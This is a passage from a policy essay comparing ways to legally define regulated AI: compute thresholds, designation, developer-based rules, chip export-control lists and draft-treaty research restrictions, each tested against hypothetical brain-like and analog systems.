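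This flexibility also makes the rules less predictable for honest developers. They can calculate before training whether their model will pass 10^25 FLOP, but they can't predict whether officials will later decide that it has an equivalent impact. Providers can contest a designation, which protects them from arbitrary decisions but could also delay action on a dangerous model.

### Rules for developers

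A regulator doesn't need to describe a model if the law applies to the company that makes it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. They say many of the risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and uses unreleased ones internally. They suggest identifying the companies by a measure such as spending on AI research and development, which would also spare small firms.

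State laws have moved partly towards rules that do not depend on a known design. California's act applies its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But the developer must also have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the revenue test only narrows the group that the compute threshold covers. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it that December brought it closer to California's law, including by adopting the revenue test.

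A rule based only on total research spending would cover both invented cases if a large AI company were responsible, whether it used transformers, artificial neurons or light. A start-up with the same brain-like system would stay under a $100 million limit unless it spent years on research or had a large staff. Renting the H100s for its training at $2.50 an hour would cost only about $140,000, so most of its budget would go on salaries and failed experiments.

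Developer-based rules are also poorly suited to a secret state project, which has no revenue and may spread its spending over several ministries. Companies could also try to split up, although California counts the revenue of affiliates. An international agreement could require governments to declare any institution that spends heavily on AI, but to find an undeclared one, inspectors would need the same financial evidence and informants as for any hidden programme. Developer-based rules are better suited to making known companies disclose new designs than to finding unknown organisations.

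### Lists of hardware

Export controls have to define AI chips precisely enough for a customs officer to apply. The US list uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 counts the two operations in each step, and the bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion such steps a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it is about twice as fast, so its TPP barely changes. This stops a manufacturer from getting a lower TPP by quoting the speed for a different number format.

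The October 2023 version of the main entry, 3A090, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips above 1,600 if they pack enough performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips. The 2022 version applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. Aarne and Petrie judge that the 2023 update successfully covered the relevant chips, because buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling.

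That is good evidence that regulators can define familiar chips and correct a definition within about a year. But the correction made the rule less clear for analog chips. The 2022 version covered them explicitly and scored them as if each operation used 8 bits, so an analog chip would have reached 4,800 at 600 trillion operations a second. The 2023 version refers to chips with "digital processing units". Most analog chips contain some digital circuits, so a regulator might still argue that they qualify, but the entry no longer has a method for scoring the analog part.

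The older control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, takes the opposite approach. Its entry 4A004 covers "neural computers" and "optical computers". It defines neural computers as devices that imitate neurons and can change the strength and number of their connections in response to earlier data. Optical computers represent data with light, and their logic elements are directly coupled optical devices. Neither definition sets a minimum speed, so even a slow laboratory device could qualify.

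The entry is broad but might miss the analog model. A chip with fixed weights can't change its connections in response to data, so it may not count as a neural computer, though a chip that can also train a model probably does. Optical processors like Lightmatter's repeatedly convert signals between light and electronics, so a lawyer could argue that their optical parts are not directly coupled. The drafters tried to describe unconventional hardware in advance, but they still had to guess how it would work.

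Hardware lists do not identify the brain-like system if it runs on ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, although the most powerful ones are not dramatically slower than those in data centres. They argue that there are too few of these chips for anyone to gather a huge number unnoticed, but 10^23 FLOP would not require a huge number. They accept that small amounts of computing might turn out to be dangerous, but think it would then be impractical to recall the chips already sold.

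Export lists also regulate sales across borders, not what a country builds for itself, and China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. An AI treaty could use their definitions but would also have to apply them to domestic factories and owners.

### Restrictions on research

All these rules apply to something that already exists, such as a chip, a company or a model, or to a training run about to start. Article VIII of the draft treaty would apply earlier, by restricting research that "would materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification". Besides research on training across many sites and on evading the compute thresholds, the article covers training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the computing it needs. It also covers advances in making AI-relevant chips and designs for faster or more efficient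 ones.

An international body would class each restricted activity as controlled (allowed under supervision) or prohibited. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others with it.

Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research but consider it necessary, because better methods would eventually make a limit on computing alone useless. They also warn that an agreement covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for a kind of AI that doesn't meet the definition. This is the strongest reason for a broad rule, since under every other approach a programme gains by finding something the drafters failed to name.

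The restrictions could cover both invented cases. Scher and colleagues would add brain-inspired AI to the restrictions if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The ban on designing more efficient AI chips would cover the analog hardware if the hardware met the treaty's definition of an AI chip.

The rule's terms are hard to define. Few researchers could say whether a new theory of how neurons learn "materially advances" towards a system that nobody has built. Of the two clauses on evasion, the one on scattered training depends on a method's effect, so it could apply to people with innocent aims. Evolution strategies, for example, need little communication between chips, which could make scattered training easier, but their developers had scientific reasons for improving them. The clause on evading thresholds depends on the designer's intent, and a designer can nearly always claim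 to have wanted a more efficient method.

Restrictions on ideas also have an uncomfortable history. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule violates free speech. The government also classed cryptography as a military item until 1996, which held back its civilian use. The draft cites these laws to show that such restrictions are feasible, but they are equally good evidence of how far restrictions can spread.

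A more encouraging precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some especially dangerous experiments. But those scientists were limiting their own work, whereas under the draft treaty an international body would impose limits on people who might not accept the reasons for them.

Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse the centralised infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They answer that uncontrolled development would concentrate far more power, and suggest narrow powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards. The comparison matters only to someone who accepts their view of where AI is heading, and it would do little to help a scientist whom the police wrongly investigated.

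Adapting the rules quickly can also conflict with preventing abuse. The head of the international body could extend the research restrictions immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Their vetoes limit officials' power, but also let either government block a ban on a new method that it hopes to exploit.

### What does a broader rule cost?

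| Approach | Brain-like system | Analog model | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Below the EU and California lines; needs approval under the draft treaty | Covered only if there is an agreed way to convert its operations | How much computation the training took |
| Designation | Possible | Possible | That the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
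| Developer-based rule | Covered if the developer is large | Covered if the developer is large | Revenue or spending |
| Hardware list | Not covered on unlisted chips | Uncertain under both the US and Wassenaar entries | What the hardware is and how fast it runs |
| Research restrictions | Could be covered | Could be covered | What the research would lead to, or what it was for |

The approaches that work best on unfamiliar designs also affect the most people. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the EU's threshold applied to about 20 models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A research restriction broad enough to include brain-inspired AI would also affect neuroscientists, nearly all of whom would be doing lawful work.

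Broad rules also make a breach harder to prove. Inspectors who find records of a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP can compare the figure with the limit, and a government that contests the result has to dispute the calculation. But if they find a notebook describing a new learning rule, each side can produce experts who disagree about its importance, and a government that wants to protect its own laboratory could prolong that dispute much more easily.

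The draft treaty presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the numerical limits on training is aiming for superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. Because the presumption depends on those limits, it is least useful against a design that stays below them or whose training nobody knows how to measure.

Drafters can combine a broad prohibition with narrow, measurable duties, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its general purpose criterion and its lists of chemicals. A duty to report can also be broader than a ban, because applying it unnecessarily means some paperwork for an honest researcher rather than the end of the project. A reporting duty is also easier to enforce. Inspectors who found the brain-like system would only have to show that the laboratory had tested a broadly capable AI and failed to report it, not that the system was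 a step towards superintelligence. The draft treaty already does something similar on a small scale by having each country set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries in restricted fields.
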